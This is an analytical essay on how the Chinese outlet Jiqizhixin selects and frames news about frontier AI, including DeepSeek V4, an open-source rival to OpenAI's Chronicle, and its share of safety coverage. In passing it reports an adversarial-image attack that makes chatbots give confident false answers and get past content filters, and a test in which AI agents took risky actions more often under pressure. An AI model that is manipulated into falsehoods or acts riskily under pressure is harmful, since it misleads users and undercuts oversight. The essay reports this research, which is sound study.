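An outlet can influence what people hear about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day and the laboratories that build them, through selection and framing. Selection is its choice of which events and papers to cover. Framing is what it puts first, stresses, explains or omits in a story. Either has an effect if it changes what readers know, believe or do.

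Selection, framing and effects on readers each need different evidence. To study selection, a researcher needs a full list of the outlet's articles over some period and an independent list of what it could have covered, such as every model released by ten laboratories. To study framing, the researcher needs to compare an article, ideally in the original Chinese, with its source. Evidence of an effect has to come from readers, not from the articles alone. For example, an experiment could have similar people read different versions of a story and then answer questions about it.

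Two accurate articles about the same document can leave readers remembering different things, depending on what the editor leads with. In January 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. The list of authors includes "several Claude models", so one editor might lead with AI models helping to write their own rules. Another might lead with the instruction that Claude should generally put safety, including human oversight, ahead of being helpful.

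An outlet that translates an announcement also chooses its wording and the order of its facts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) calls the model "a significant leap in intelligence". The company's own Chinese version, *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), uses 大躍進, "great leap forward", which is also the name of Mao Zedong's disastrous economic campaign. The page is in the traditional characters used in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and the phrase can just mean a big advance, but an editor in Beijing might well choose another. OpenAI starts with praise for the model and later explains that users who reach their limit get a smaller version. For readers deciding whether to pay, the limit might be the better lead.

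### Three articles from spring 2026

The three Jiqizhixin articles below, from April and May 2026, cover a model from a Chinese laboratory, a product from an American one and a safety finding. They were chosen for their subjects and because BestHub has English versions, so they can show how framing works but not how often Jiqizhixin frames stories in a particular way.

GPT-5 and Claude's constitution would have been more prominent cases, but it is unclear how Jiqizhixin covered them. It may well have published several articles on each that a search would miss, because search engines index WeChat poorly. BestHub's English also limits what we can conclude from the three cases. Its headlines may be milder or more excited than the Chinese ones, and its short summaries of the articles on the American product and the safety finding don't show whom Jiqizhixin quoted.

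The headline of Machine Heart's *DeepSeek V4 Unveiled* also lists the model's two versions, its million-token context and its new attention architecture. The article opens with how much text each version, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, can take in and produce. It then covers the programming documentation, where to download the model, and a setting that controls how hard it reasons. With these details, a developer could start testing V4 the same day, but the opening quotes nobody and mentions no risks.

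DeepSeek called V4-Pro, in its maximum reasoning mode, "the best open-source model available today". But in the passage of its technical report that Fortune quoted, DeepSeek put V4 slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about three to six months behind the frontier. Machine Heart's opening includes neither claim. This avoids hype, but a reader who stops there doesn't learn how good V4 is, only what it can accept and how to run it.

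BestHub's summary of the article also gives a reduction of up to 73% in computation compared with V3, which is slightly wrong. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2, a later model than V3, when the context is a million tokens long, which is a reduction of 73%. V4-Flash needs only 10%, a reduction of 90%, so "up to 73%" is wrong for V4 as a whole. These mistakes make V4 look less efficient than it is, and they may be BestHub's rather than the article's.

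Foreign writers framed the release differently. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, considered V4's benchmark scores competitive but not the best, and concentrated on how efficiently it handles long texts. Trivium China (2026), a research firm that follows Chinese policy, called the performance disappointing. It argued that a shortage of computing power had forced DeepSeek to be inventive but also limited its progress, and noted reports that the company was seeking outside funding for the first time.

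Jiqizhixin published at least two more articles about V4 by 25 April. One was the comparison with Kimi, which BestHub headlined as a collaboration "Redefining China's AI Landscape". The other, listed on the Machine Heart page, reported that the Chinese chip company Cambricon could run V4 on its release day, "Uniting Two Chinese AI Leaders". Trivium China also thought the move to Chinese chips was important, but explained it as a way around a shortage. An engineer who read only the two headlines would see a national success and might not think about the shortage behind it.

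OpenAI's Chronicle, which came with a $100-a-month subscription, gives an AI system a lasting memory of what appears on the user's screen. Jiqizhixin's article is mainly about OpenChronicle, an open-source alternative that a group of young developers released in response within 48 hours. OpenChronicle runs on the user's own computer and works with any model. BestHub's headline begins with the "Post‑00 Team", using a Chinese term for people born after 2000, and mentions OpenAI's product only as a "$100/Month Feature".

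The risk described in the summary is about who controls and owns an AI system's memory. That concern is sensible for software that watches a screen, but it is also the one that most favours OpenChronicle, whose main selling point is local control. The summary omits the risk that a thief or a malicious program could read the detailed record of someone's work that a local tool still stores. OpenAI's account of how it protects the data would be the obvious comparison to the developers' criticism.

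Jiqizhixin presents some American work without treating it as something for a challenger to beat. On the same day it covered Decoupled DiLoCo, a method from Jeff Dean of Google and colleagues for training a large model across different kinds of hardware, so that a fault in one place needn't stop the rest. BestHub's headline leads with Dean's name and says that such training "Is Now Feasible". The summary explains the method's parts and reports less network traffic with no loss of model quality, much as a research group would describe its own paper.

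On 31 May, Jiqizhixin covered work by researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, who changed an image too slightly for people to notice. Given the image, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok confidently gave false answers. BestHub's headline names GPT-5.4 and Claude, and its summary names the university before the possible harms, which include defamation, getting past content filters, and "AI authority laundering", which presumably means making a lie more believable by having a trusted AI system repeat it.

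This is a concrete description of risk, with an attacker, a method and victims, and an engineer can try to build a defence. All the models named in the summary are American, and it doesn't indicate whether the researchers tested any Chinese ones. An engineer in Shanghai whose product runs on Qwen would find that the most useful thing to know. If the paper has no such results, mentioning that would stop readers from assuming that only American models are vulnerable.

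### How much of its coverage is about safety

There doesn't seem to be any published count of Jiqizhixin's articles on AI safety. BestHub's list of articles tagged "AI safety" credits four to the outlet between 7 April and 31 May 2026:

- the ETH Zurich study
- a 70-page survey of dangers from robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world
- an article on the weaknesses of current methods for evaluating models
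- a review of research on steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activity to control its behaviour.

All four are about technical research. The article on evaluation also shows how framing can change the apparent purpose of a safety topic. It argues that current tests measure existing models well but don't anticipate new kinds of ability, which is worrying if a new ability is dangerous. BestHub instead calls evaluation a bottleneck "Holding Back LLM Progress" in its headline. An engineer could conclude that better tests are mainly a way to build better models.

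Other channels on the list covered company decisions and public warnings about safety. Two wrote about Anthropic's decision not to release its Claude Mythos model to the public. Another covered a speech in which Geoffrey Hinton warned that only about 1% of AI research deals with safety. Jiqizhixin may also have covered both stories without appearing on the list, because BestHub carries only part of its output and applies the tag loosely. For example, the list includes articles about a Japanese accounting firm and the supply chain for humanoid robots.

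A smaller sample has the same limits. Of the nine Jiqizhixin articles that BestHub listed for 24 and 25 April, four explained new methods, two were about DeepSeek V4, and the other three covered the ICLR awards, Jensen Huang's interview and OpenChronicle. None was about safety, but V4's release and the awards made these unusually busy days. A proper count would need at least two people to independently sort a year of Jiqizhixin's WeChat articles. Including AI Era and QbitAI would make the count more informative, since a low share of safety articles at Jiqizhixin would mean little if its rivals had the same share.

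A shortage of Chinese voices wouldn't explain a low share. Ding mentioned a long essay on AI safety by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang and an article by Zhou Zhihua, who leads a laboratory at Nanjing University. Zhou argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI even if it is possible.

Critics have complained about exaggerated AI news in both languages, but none seems to have singled out Jiqizhixin's headlines. Ding blamed media sensationalism for part of the West's inflated view of Chinese AI, and found some of the best correctives in Chinese. One was an essay by Li Guofei, a respected investment writer, whose sources inside Tencent described scattered customer data and "pitifully few" engineers working on algorithms. In April 2026, a channel on BestHub's list complained that companies were using limited data and staged scarcity to sell security models. It was criticizing the companies'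 marketing, but an outlet that repeats a launch announcement helps spread that marketing.

### What Chinese media rules allow

China's rules on internet news, in force since June 2017, require a licence to publish news on websites, apps and public accounts such as WeChat's Official Accounts. They define news as reports and commentary on public affairs, such as politics, the economy, military matters and diplomacy, and on sudden events in society. Privately funded companies may not do original reporting on these subjects. With the right licence, they can republish articles from approved state outlets but must not distort the headlines.

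An article on chip export controls, military AI or a new Chinese law on AI could count as news in this sense, but a paper on optimal transport does not. In practice, private outlets have a lot of room. 36Kr, for example, does original business reporting. It isn't known what licence Jiqizhixin holds, if any, or whether the authorities have ever told it to change or remove an article.

36Kr's translation of a ChinaTalk article shows that political material can be cut from a story. The article, by Zilan Qian, was about why American companies build AI girlfriends and Chinese companies build AI boyfriends. The translation left out her comparison of American and Chinese regulation, her argument that Beijing's interest in the subject comes from low birth rates, and a passage on Talkie, a Chinese app that disappeared from the American App Store, as a possible security threat. It also changed "Great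 Firewall", the common name for China's system of internet blocking, to "Great Wall".

Qian guessed that some cuts were political and others were for length. Readers of the translation got a story about products and customers that left out most of the original's material on the government, and those who didn't know of the English version had no way to notice.

This example is about 36Kr, and there is no comparable evidence for Jiqizhixin. If Jiqizhixin does publish little about AI policy, the cause might be the rules, or it might be the audience, because engineers subscribe to a research outlet to read about research. Its coverage of policy documents from abroad would help test this. If Jiqizhixin explained Claude's constitution in detail but avoided equally relevant Chinese regulations, readers' lack of interest would be a less convincing explanation.

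### Whether it changes what readers think

Many of Jiqizhixin's readers can do without it, which is the main reason to doubt that it shapes their views. Ding wrote that "Most Chinese researchers can read English". McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, noted in its interview with him that many Chinese developers read English papers and even help to write them. These readers can check an article against its source and find arguments about it on Zhihu or rumours on Xiaohongshu.

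Jiqizhixin's readers can also follow other Chinese channels. According to BestHub's list, two of them covered Anthropic's work on introspection adapters, small additions to a language model that get it to report behaviours it has learned, including hidden ones. Two covered AutoControl Arena, a safety test in which AI agents' rate of risky behaviour rose from 21.7% to 54.5% under pressure and temptation. If Jiqizhixin passed over either paper, a reader who subscribed to a few other channels would probably still have heard of it.

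This objection is strong for a researcher's own specialty. Someone who trains language models for a living will read DeepSeek's technical report whatever Jiqizhixin puts first. The objection is weaker outside that specialty, because nobody has time to read thousands of conference papers. Framing is also easier to correct than selection. Readers who doubt Jiqizhixin's description of a paper can look the paper up, but they can't look up one they have never heard of, and the other channels help with that only if they choose different stories.

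Jiqizhixin therefore probably has more influence over which papers and products its readers notice than over what they conclude about them. This judgement is based on how people are likely to use the outlet, not on evidence from its readers.

The influence would matter most for readers who make decisions about AI without reading papers, such as students choosing a research field, investors, managers, and engineers at companies with no research team. A year of articles about new methods, with few about safety, could affect what students think the field consists of. The influence would also matter for researchers reading outside their specialty, such as a computer vision expert reading about Anthropic's constitution. An engineer misled about V4 can run the model and find out within a day, but a reader with a mistaken idea of how a laboratory handles safety has no such test and may keep the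 idea for years.
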